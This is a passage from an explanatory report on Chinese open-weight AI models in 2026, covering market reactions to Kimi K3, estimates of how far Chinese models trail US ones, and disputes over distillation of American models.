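The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) predicts that Anthropic's shares will become the sector's benchmark. When the next strong Chinese model is released, economists will at least be able to measure how the shares of a heavily traded American lab react.

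Moonshot gained far less than its American rivals supposedly lost. Its valuation rose from US$31.5 billion earlier in 2026 to US$35 billion after a funding round that followed K3, and to about US$50 billion by October. The Straits Times' *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* gives the US$35 billion figure in Singapore dollars. A smaller gain is to be expected for a company that lets others download its product. If K3 did take hundreds of billions of dollars of future profit from OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the benefit would go to customers through lower prices, as Zhao's study suggests happened after R1.

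### Why other releases attracted less attention

Commentators in July 2026 called K3 the second DeepSeek shock, so they evidently hadn't seen Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) or DeepSeek V4 (April 2026) as one. When Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, Mint's report on the launch mentioned investors' worry in July but no new fall. This is weak evidence, because small reactions don't make headlines and Taboga measured only the two famous cases.

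If these models did move markets less, the most likely reason is that they surprised investors less. A share price already reflects what investors expect, so only the difference between the news and that expectation should move it. For example, K2 Thinking's rumoured training cost was lower than the figure that had caused alarm ten months earlier, so if low training costs were enough to bring down chip shares, its release should have done so. But by then investors had watched spending on chips rise for most of a year after R1.

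DeepSeek V4 likewise confirmed what investors already knew, that DeepSeek sold capable models cheaply. The company had cut its prices by 75 percent shortly before K3 appeared, according to The Next Web, and V4 was then far cheaper than K3. But it was K3 that frightened investors, because they had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones so soon.

K3.1 Pro is the strongest evidence against the idea that a model's quality drives investors' reaction. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, and it was at least as strong a competitor as K3 had been. But it was an improved version of a well-known model, and Mint noted that Z.ai and DeepSeek had been catching up with K3. Investors therefore more or less expected another strong Chinese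 model that autumn.

R1 and K3 are also a biased sample of Chinese releases, because they became famous for coinciding with falls in share prices. The S&P 500 falls by 1.5 percent over a day or two several times in most years, so with enough Chinese releases, some will coincide with such a fall by chance. A fairer test would calculate abnormal returns around the release of every Chinese model that came within a set distance of the frontier, including those that no one connected with the stock market.

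Even that test would detect only sudden changes. Investors may lower their forecasts gradually, as each release makes them less confident in the profits of American AI companies. Nvidia was worth nearly $5 trillion in January 2026 and $3.6 trillion on the day Anthropic listed, a larger loss than on 27 January 2025. The Korea Times attributes the gloom of those weeks to doubts about whether AI spending and debt would pay off. Competition from cheaper models is one reason they might not, but an event study cannot explain a slow decline with many possible causes.

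## How far behind the US frontier are Chinese open-weight models?

Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese open-weight models one to eight months behind the best public American ones, with most estimates between four and eight. The lowest figures are for Kimi K3, but another measurement puts that model about five months behind. The estimates differ mostly because evaluators choose different tests and convert scores into months in different ways.

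### From test scores to months

A capability gap is the time between a model's release and the earlier date on which the frontier reached the same level. Measuring it requires a single scale for models that took different tests in different years. Epoch AI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, both build this scale with item response theory, a method psychologists developed to compare students who had answered different exam questions. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty at the same time, choosing the values that best predict which models solved which tasks.

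CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which only the difference between ability and difficulty matters. In points, the formula is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400)).

On this scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1. A model 200 points stronger has odds of √10, or about 3.16, and solves the task 76 percent of the time (3.16 / 4.16). The same 200 points would raise a success rate of 90 percent only to about 97 percent, so easy tests make strong models look closer together than they are.

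CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. CAISI found that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. V4 Pro came out in April 2026, so CAISI put the gap at about eight months.

Usually no earlier US model has exactly the same score as the Chinese model, so the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) gives the lag as a range in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had launched 49 days earlier, and lower than Claude Fable 5, launched 37 days earlier. The US frontier must have passed K3's score between those two launches, so K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. An analyst can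 also fit a trend line to the scores of each country's best models and measure how far apart in time the lines are, which gives 2.9 months on the same index. This method is less sensitive to the timing of individual releases, but it is slow to register a change of pace, so it could overstate K3's lag if Moonshot is now improving faster than the earlier trend.

All these figures are backward-looking. A forward-looking gap is the time a Chinese developer will need to reach today's frontier. It has to be forecast, and it can be much longer if the frontier has just jumped.

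The size of the gap depends on the dates used, too. K3's weights came out 11 days after its launch, so the gap was 11 days longer for people who wanted to download it. A model also falls further behind every time an American lab releases something better. If a developer publishes a new model every three months, its newest model is on average six weeks old, so the gap averaged over time will be six weeks longer than the gap on release day.

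### The estimates

CAISI's first two evaluations did not estimate the gap in months. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) found that the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every test. The difference was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. In December 2025, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test (93.1 against 91.8 percent) but far lower on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises (40.0 against 73.5).

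K2 Thinking scored below Claude Opus 4, which was released five and a half months earlier, on all three of CAISI's software and cybersecurity tests. On those tasks, K2 Thinking was therefore more than that far behind the US frontier.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and, unlike CAISI's formula, estimates how sharply each one separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared open with closed models from any country. It found an average gap of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch had reported in October 2025. The four-month figure is lower than the seven-month one partly because it leaves out 2023 and 2024.

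Epoch AI puts the same four-month gap at eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that pace, eight points take about seven months, nearly twice the four months Epoch reports.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, has measured the gap only for cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. In unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had found a gap of six to ten months. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap for AI in general at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

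DeepSeek's own figure of three to six months, which the Council on Foreign Relations quotes from V4's technical paper, is in the same range.

| Source and date | Chinese model | Tests | Comparable American model | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Broad | Below GPT-5 on almost every test | None given |
| CAISI, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Four fields | Below Opus 4 in software and cybersecurity | None given |
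| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | Capabilities Index | – | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | GPT-5.2 | About 6, from the release dates |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
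| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Capabilities Index, preliminary | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4–5.3 |

The Artificial Analysis figure for K3 is more trustworthy than the Capabilities Index score, because Artificial Analysis tested the model itself, while scaling01 calculated the score from a handful of results by Epoch AI and Moonshot. That score was 155.5, with a 90 percent range from 153.9 to 158.2. At 14 points a year, that range alone spans nearly four months of progress.

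CAISI does not seem to have published a general evaluation of K3 or its successor, K3.1 Pro. In July, it and UK AISI tested K3 on cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed K3 above GLM-5.2 and significantly below the newest American models, but did not express the gap in months. For K3.1 Pro, the main evidence is still Moonshot's own scores and the public rankings.

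### Why the estimates disagree

K3's results varied widely by subject. It led Arena's front-end coding test with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. The Decoder reports that K3 solved about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics questions, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90 percent. According to scaling01, K3 also trailed GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, though that model was seven months old. Any single figure for K3's lag therefore averages a lead in front-end coding with a gap of more than seven months in mathematics.

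The average then depends on how much each subject counts. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index in July, and K3 was good at both. The analyst regards that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch's for general ability. That seems right, so a software company and a mathematics department could reasonably quote different gaps.

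If current trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's. One possible explanation is that the Artificial Analysis scale stops at 100, which compresses the leaders' scores as they approach the top. When the analyst scaling01 corrected for this, the fastest Chinese developers were still improving faster than the American ones at their peak. scaling01 suggests that following is easier than leading, and that developers can train for the skills that raise scores on a popular index.

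Developers choose the tests they publish, which tends to favour their own models. Moonshot's launch table for K3 had 35 tests, of which 24 measured vision or agentic work. None covered cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which were then only weeks or months old. CAISI judged it comparable to a model from the previous December.

CAISI made a similar comparison for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests in DeepSeek's paper, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. On CAISI's tests, it performed about as well as GPT-5. DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro was three to six months behind the frontier and CAISI estimated eight, so they disagree by less than the test scores suggest.

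Unpublished tests should be more reliable, because a developer cannot have trained a model on their questions. CAISI's main unpublished test is PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language and hidden test cases check the result. The table uses scores from CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 to compare PortBench with SWE-bench Verified, a public test of repairing real software.

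| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 behind on the unpublished one, PortBench. PortBench evidently measures a somewhat different skill, at which GPT-5.5 was unusually good, since Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on the public test but lost to it by 17 points on PortBench. GLM-5.2's larger deficit on PortBench is therefore not enough to conclude that Z.ai trained it for the public test. Opus 4.8's odds of success were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. Leaked or rehearsed questions may explain some of the difference between public and unpublished results, but these scores do not show how much.

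The gap is wider on longer tasks. AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity problems, with five attempts at each, and GLM-5.2 performed like models released four months earlier. The institute also tested models on simulated company networks, one of which requires 32 steps in the right order and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also almost seven months old and had not been at the frontier in cybersecurity even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a particular skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

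A test's set-up can favour either side. AISI did not optimise its prompts and settings for each open model, and acknowledges that it probably underestimates these models slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so it used the prompt. It also ran the models on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. But it gave every model the same token limit on long tasks, which disadvantages models that need more tokens to reach an answer.

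CAISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards for the ability tests, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This is the right way to compare what models can do. But an ordinary customer's version of an American model may refuse cybersecurity tasks, so the practical gap in that area is smaller for them.

### Has China caught up, or is the gap widening?

The day after K3's launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's commanding lead was gone. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk at Cambridge, replied "No it didn't" in a post that thezvi quotes with approval in *On Kimi K3*. In April, before K3, Rogelberg (2026) had reported a similar conclusion from Stanford's annual AI Index in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*. In June, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still put the lead at six to nine months,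 according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes his report under a headline that puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

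Even on the index most favourable to K3, the gap is longer than a couple of weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week before K3, scored higher, and the frontier had passed K3's level at least five weeks before K3 appeared. Fedasiuk has better support for disputing the conventional estimate of six to eight months, since the gap on Epoch's index is about five months. He told The Washington Post that the contest is over who provides "the digital lifeblood of the global economy". For that purpose, a model has to be good enough at ordinary work, where K3 was closest to the frontier, rather than at the hardest mathematics.

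The Decoder drew the opposite conclusion from CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro, that the gap keeps widening. In the text of the evaluation, CAISI makes the milder claim that the American frontier tends to lead the Chinese one by roughly eight months. Two months later, its assessment of GLM-5.2 implied a six-month gap. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, reported the British results in his newsletter, *Import AI 465*, as a sign that the gap in cybersecurity was shrinking.

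If the frontier is speeding up, the gap can shrink when measured in months but grow when measured in ability. For example, if American models improve by 25 points a month and Chinese models are eight months behind, the gap is 200 points. If the pace then doubles and the delay falls to six months, the gap grows to 300 points. Something like this has probably happened. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the two before. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored about 460 points higher than GPT-5 after eight and a half months, a gain of about 54 points a month.

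At that pace, CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, equals only about two weeks. The margin covers chance variation in the scores but not the choice of tests, which raises a more serious objection to CAISI's method. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw V4 Pro's results, so it did not choose tests because V4 Pro had done badly on them. But it still had to decide which subjects to include and how much weight to give each.

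CAISI gave equal weight to five fields when it assessed V4 Pro. One was abstract reasoning, for which it listed only ARC-AGI-2, a test whose puzzles are mostly kept private. V4 Pro scored 46 percent on that test, against 79 for GPT-5.5. V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics tests, but together those counted only as much as ARC-AGI-2. CAISI left abstract reasoning out when it assessed GLM-5.2. That change may explain some of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six, because GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on every software, science and mathematics test that both models took.

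Outsiders cannot check PortBench, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on its main cybersecurity test from only part of the tasks. The agency also has a political assignment. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to assess Chinese models, and the NIST announcement of September 2025 quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying "American AI dominates". This is a reason to seek confirmation elsewhere, and the British institute provides some on cybersecurity. It used different short tasks and also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6. CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese models, such as its finding that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

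CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro is eight months behind is therefore at the high end of the credible range, but it is only a month above Epoch's average for Chinese models since 2023. For K3, about five months is a better estimate of the gap in general ability than six weeks, though six weeks is closer to the gap a web developer would have noticed.

### Models that nobody outside the labs can use

Every estimate so far compares models that outsiders could test. If American labs hold back their best models for longer than Chinese labs do, the public gap is smaller than the real one. In July the analyst scaling01 suggested that this explained much of K3's apparent success. The analyst thought OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because they did not know what the government would let them release. In November 2026 Axios reported that both companies had internal models far more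 powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*).

Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how long public comparisons can lag behind the models developers have internally. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026. Selected organisations got access on 7 April, and the public got the restricted Fable 5 in June. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview scored 161 on Epoch's index and Fable 5 scored 160. A comparison of public models would therefore have missed roughly this level of capability for about three and a half months, though the February version may not have been as good as the one Anthropic described in April.

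A model like Mythos Preview barely changes the backward-looking gap. K3 would have been about five months behind even without Mythos Preview, because the frontier had passed K3's level before either of them came out. AISI's own figures show that GLM-5.2 had caught up with the American models of February, but AISI similarly warns that this does not mean open models will soon repeat the much larger jumps in cybersecurity that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

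A forecast by scaling01 does take these jumps into account. Based on the trend across all Chinese models, scaling01 projected that one would reach Mythos Preview's score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's limited release. Moonshot's own trend was steeper and gave a projected date of 23 December 2026, eight and a half months after the release. The ranges around these dates were several months wide.

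K3.1 Pro may have beaten that forecast, since it outscored Fable 5.1 on most of Moonshot's tests. If those tests are a fair guide, a Chinese developer reached Fable 5's class in October, four and a half months after the public got access to models of that class. The lag was six and a half months counted from the limited release of Mythos Preview, and eight months counted from the day Anthropic's staff could use it. A score on Epoch's index would be better evidence than the tests Moonshot selected.

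The analyst had also expected K3's apparent catch-up to look absurd once Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. But on the Artificial Analysis index, K3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-6 Astra. K3's strong showing in July was evidently only partly due to the two companies holding models back.

Chinese developers have unreleased models too. Moonshot's engineers were using an early version of K3 for their own work before the launch, so a fair comparison would compare both countries' internal models. American labs probably wait longer to release models, partly because they do more safety testing, which scaling01 thinks could add a month to the gap. Test scores also don't measure computing power, and if two countries have equally good models, the one that can run many more copies is more capable. Some leading Chinese developers have warned that China may have fallen further behind at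 the frontier, and experts quoted by Egypt Independent point to the country's restricted access to advanced chips.

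## How much do Chinese models owe to American models and chips?

Chinese developers relied openly on American models before they had strong ones of their own. The Straits Times' *China's rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* reports that a model from 01.AI, a start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, topped a ranking of open models in November 2023 and borrowed some of its technology from Meta's LLaMA. Lee said that most developers did the same and that his company had trained the model from scratch on its own data. Tobin writes in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* that when OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, programmers there mostly turned to Meta's models.

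DeepSeek and Moonshot now design their own architectures, and the dispute has shifted to how much Chinese developers rely on American models' outputs and American chips. They may have trained their models on answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini, whose owners forbid this. They also train and run many of their models on American-designed chips, some of which the US government does not allow them to buy.

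### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In the classic version, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that rates one word 90 percent likely to come next and another 8 percent. The student learns from the second number which mistakes are nearly right.

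A developer needs the teacher's weights, or at least its full probabilities, to do this. Customers of a closed model usually get only text, so they have to use a cruder method. The developer sends the teacher many questions, throws away the bad answers and fine-tunes the student to predict the good ones token by token. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's own answers, which is how Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard* describes the technique.

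Chinese researchers have published accounts of using American models' output to train Chinese models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for an article that NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In a November 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

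Distillation can work with a small number of examples. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 from R1 to greatly improve six smaller models. Distillation saves the developer the expense of finding good solutions, either by paying experts to write them or by having a model try repeatedly. The developer still has to pay to pre-train a capable base model.

### What copying cannot teach

A standard objection to learning by imitation concerns long tasks. Suppose that a student makes a mistake on a share *ε* of its steps, and that a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of failing a task of *T* steps is then

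1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*.

With *ε* at 1 percent and *T* at 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. The same student would fail only about 10 percent of ten-step tasks. To fail only 10 percent of 100-step tasks, it could make no more than about one mistake per thousand steps.

Mistakes are so damaging because the teacher's transcripts mostly show what to do when the earlier steps went well. Once the student has opened the wrong file or misread a result, it is in a situation the teacher never demonstrated, so its next step is more likely to be wrong too.

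The formula assumes that the student cannot correct its mistakes. Reinforcement learning after copying weakens that assumption, because the student attempts the tasks itself and is rewarded if it succeeds despite its mistakes. If it learns to correct nine mistakes out of ten, the rate of fatal mistakes per step drops from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the chance of failing a 100-step task drops from 63 percent to just under 10 percent. The objection is therefore strong against a developer that stops after copying, but weaker against DeepSeek and Moonshot, which both use a great deal of reinforcement learning.

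Moonshot also distils its own models. Notes on K3's technical report, published alongside the model on Hugging Face, describe how the final model learned from the nine specialised versions by "on-policy" distillation, in which the student produces the attempts and the teachers correct them. This avoids compounding errors, because the student gets guidance in the situations it actually reaches. Moonshot can do this with its own models because it has their weights, but not with Claude, which can at best grade finished attempts.

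Copying and reinforcement learning can also complement each other. A model learns nothing from a task it never completes, since every attempt earns the same reward of zero. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, it can learn, but only with a lot of compute. A few thousand copied solutions might raise that rate to one in ten, after which reinforcement learning can produce most of the remaining improvement. Copying isn't always necessary, though. R1-Zero became much better at competition mathematics without worked solutions to imitate.

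The results on long tasks are consistent with this. A model that had only copied other models should do worst on very long programming jobs, but K3.1 Pro, which had more reinforcement learning than K3, scored highest on them in Moonshot's table.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites K3's weak areas as indirect evidence of copying. In the joint British and American tests, K3 averaged 32 percent on a test of exploiting flaws in Chrome, against 76 percent for the best American models. Anthropic blocks advanced requests of this kind, so training data collected from Claude would contain few good answers to them. This pattern suggests copying, but K3 also trailed by about 50 points on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, and Anthropic does not block mathematics. Moonshot may have put less work into both subjects than into coding.

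### The accusations and the replies

Asia Financial reports that, within days of the market's reaction to R1, OpenAI said it knew of groups in China trying to replicate its models through distillation and was reviewing whether DeepSeek had done so. Howard Lutnick, who was President Trump's nominee for commerce secretary at the time, told the Senate that he did not believe DeepSeek's work was "all above board". Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks was less critical and compared distillation to carmakers buying and taking apart one another's engines.

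Anthropic gave the first large figures in February 2026, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft*. Anthropic tied about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month, though the attack Google described involved only 100,000 queries, Lawfare reports.

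Whether 3.4 million exchanges is a lot depends on the stage of training. If each produced 2,000 tokens, they would total 6.8 billion, or about 0.04 percent of the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot pre-trained K2. But 3.4 million is more than four times the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Data on this scale could not have given Moonshot's models their general knowledge, but it could have greatly affected how they solve problems.

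In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the same accusation in a memo. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he complained that distillation let foreign developers release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He conceded that such models could match the originals on selected benchmarks but not their full performance, according to Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft*. The State Department also told its diplomats to warn other countries about distilled models, GMA News reports.

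#### Did Moonshot copy Fable 5?

Kratsios made a more specific accusation on 22 July, six days after K3's launch. He wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between means of access to avoid detection. He also defended ordinary distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) points out that this distinction would let the administration act against Chinese companies without restricting open-weight models in general. Moonshot did not comment, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded".

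Some American researchers also doubted it. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, said there had not been enough time, because Fable 5 had been public only since 1 July. He was probably counting from the date the model became available again. Anthropic had first released it on 10 June, and Fortune (2026) reports that the US government then put temporary export controls on it. Moonshot could therefore have had parts of five weeks to use the model.

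Five weeks is still far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch on Fable 5's answers, but it is long enough to add them at the end of training. DeepSeek reported 5,000 chip-hours for V3's whole post-training, which is about two and a half hours on its 2,048 chips. K3's post-training was much longer, but a last round of fine-tuning on a few hundred thousand examples need not take more than days. Hancock's objection therefore makes it very unlikely that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from Fable 5 or a larger one from earlier Claude models.

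In a different defence, the Chinese state-run Science and Technology Daily's *Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026) cited K3's published architecture, including its new kind of attention, as proof that Moonshot innovates. Moonshot does innovate, and nobody can copy an architecture from a chatbot's answers, but K3's architecture does not show where its training examples came from.

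#### The advisory of 8 September

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave the most detailed account in a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* report these claims about each company:

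| Company | American models allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Several versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT; Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work, agent tasks | SecureWorld |
| Moonshot AI | 18 models, including Fable 5 | Training Kimi K2 and K3 | CyberScoop |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT-5 | Customer service and agent tasks in Qwen | SecureWorld |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | Training its M2 model | SecureWorld |
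| StepFun | Claude, versions of GPT-5 | Coding and agent tasks in Step 4 | SecureWorld |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning | SecureWorld |

The agencies also alleged that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. SecureWorld reports that DeepSeek used distilled data to train V3 and R1, but the list of source models includes GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 3.7. Of the models listed, only some GPT-4 versions existed when DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Most of the data can only have gone into the updated versions that DeepSeek released later, so it does not explain the original R1, which shook the markets.

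The agencies called V3's training cost of about $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data". Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considers this the advisory's sharpest line. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* likewise argues that distillation should change how R1's apparent efficiency is judged. But at the GPT-4o output price Taboga lists, $10 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would have cost only $100,000, less than 2 percent of the training figure. The agencies' point holds only if "true cost" includes part of what OpenAI spent on developing the teacher model. Distillation also doesn't explain the low cost of V3's pre-training, which follows from the number of active weights, the amount of text and the speed of the chips.

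They also wrote that the campaigns had taken place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is an inference about what officials knew. SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns.

The agencies advised American companies to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. A suspect who knew about the downgrade would switch accounts. SecureWorld points out that honest customers with heavy workloads may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers too.

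#### China's answer

China's Ministry of Commerce has responded to the accusations twice. Its first statement cited the very short gap between the American and Chinese releases as a reason to disbelieve the claim about K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) translates that statement. On 9 September, the ministry called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026) has a full translation.

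CSET notes a tension in the first statement, which denies that Chinese companies distilled American models but also argues that everybody distils. The ministry's best point is that American companies train on Chinese models. The technique may be the same, but DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows such training, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models. SiliconANGLE reports that many people saw another double standard in Anthropic's February complaint, because Anthropic had trained Claude on large amounts of copyrighted text from the internet.

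### How much does distillation explain?

American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, in talks that Reuters revealed in November. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. A US official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

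The strongest evidence that Chinese researchers distil American models comes from their own papers, because they had no reason to invent it. An earlier Reuters review, carried in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), also found the practice in military research, in a set of more than 80 papers and patents. Government documents encourage distillation for use in factories, but Reuters found none instructing companies to distil American models. The figures for exchanges and accounts come from Anthropic's records and depend on its judgement about who was behind the accounts. The only public support for the claim about K3 and Fable 5 is statements by American officials. Nobody has published a measurement of how much worse any Chinese model would be without American data.

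Measuring how much the copied data helped would require training the same model twice, with and without it. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI offers an indirect test. If copying were enough, he said, everyone could easily catch up with GLM or K3 by training on their outputs, and nobody has. K3's public weights strengthen his argument, because they give a distiller the model's full output probabilities, which Claude's customers cannot get. Lambert also thinks distillation matters less as training shifts to reinforcement learning.

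The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, drew the opposite conclusion, saying in September that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). That would follow if a student model only copied a single teacher, but it can combine the strengths of several teachers and then improve by practice. K3 and its successor have already beaten leading American models on some tests.

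Distillation has most likely shortened the lag by making reinforcement learning easier to start and by showing developers what a good answer looks like. It is probably not the main reason Chinese companies can follow at all, because they would still need base models of K3's quality. The US official's claim may still be true, but a count of exchanges is not enough evidence for it.

### Where the computing power comes from

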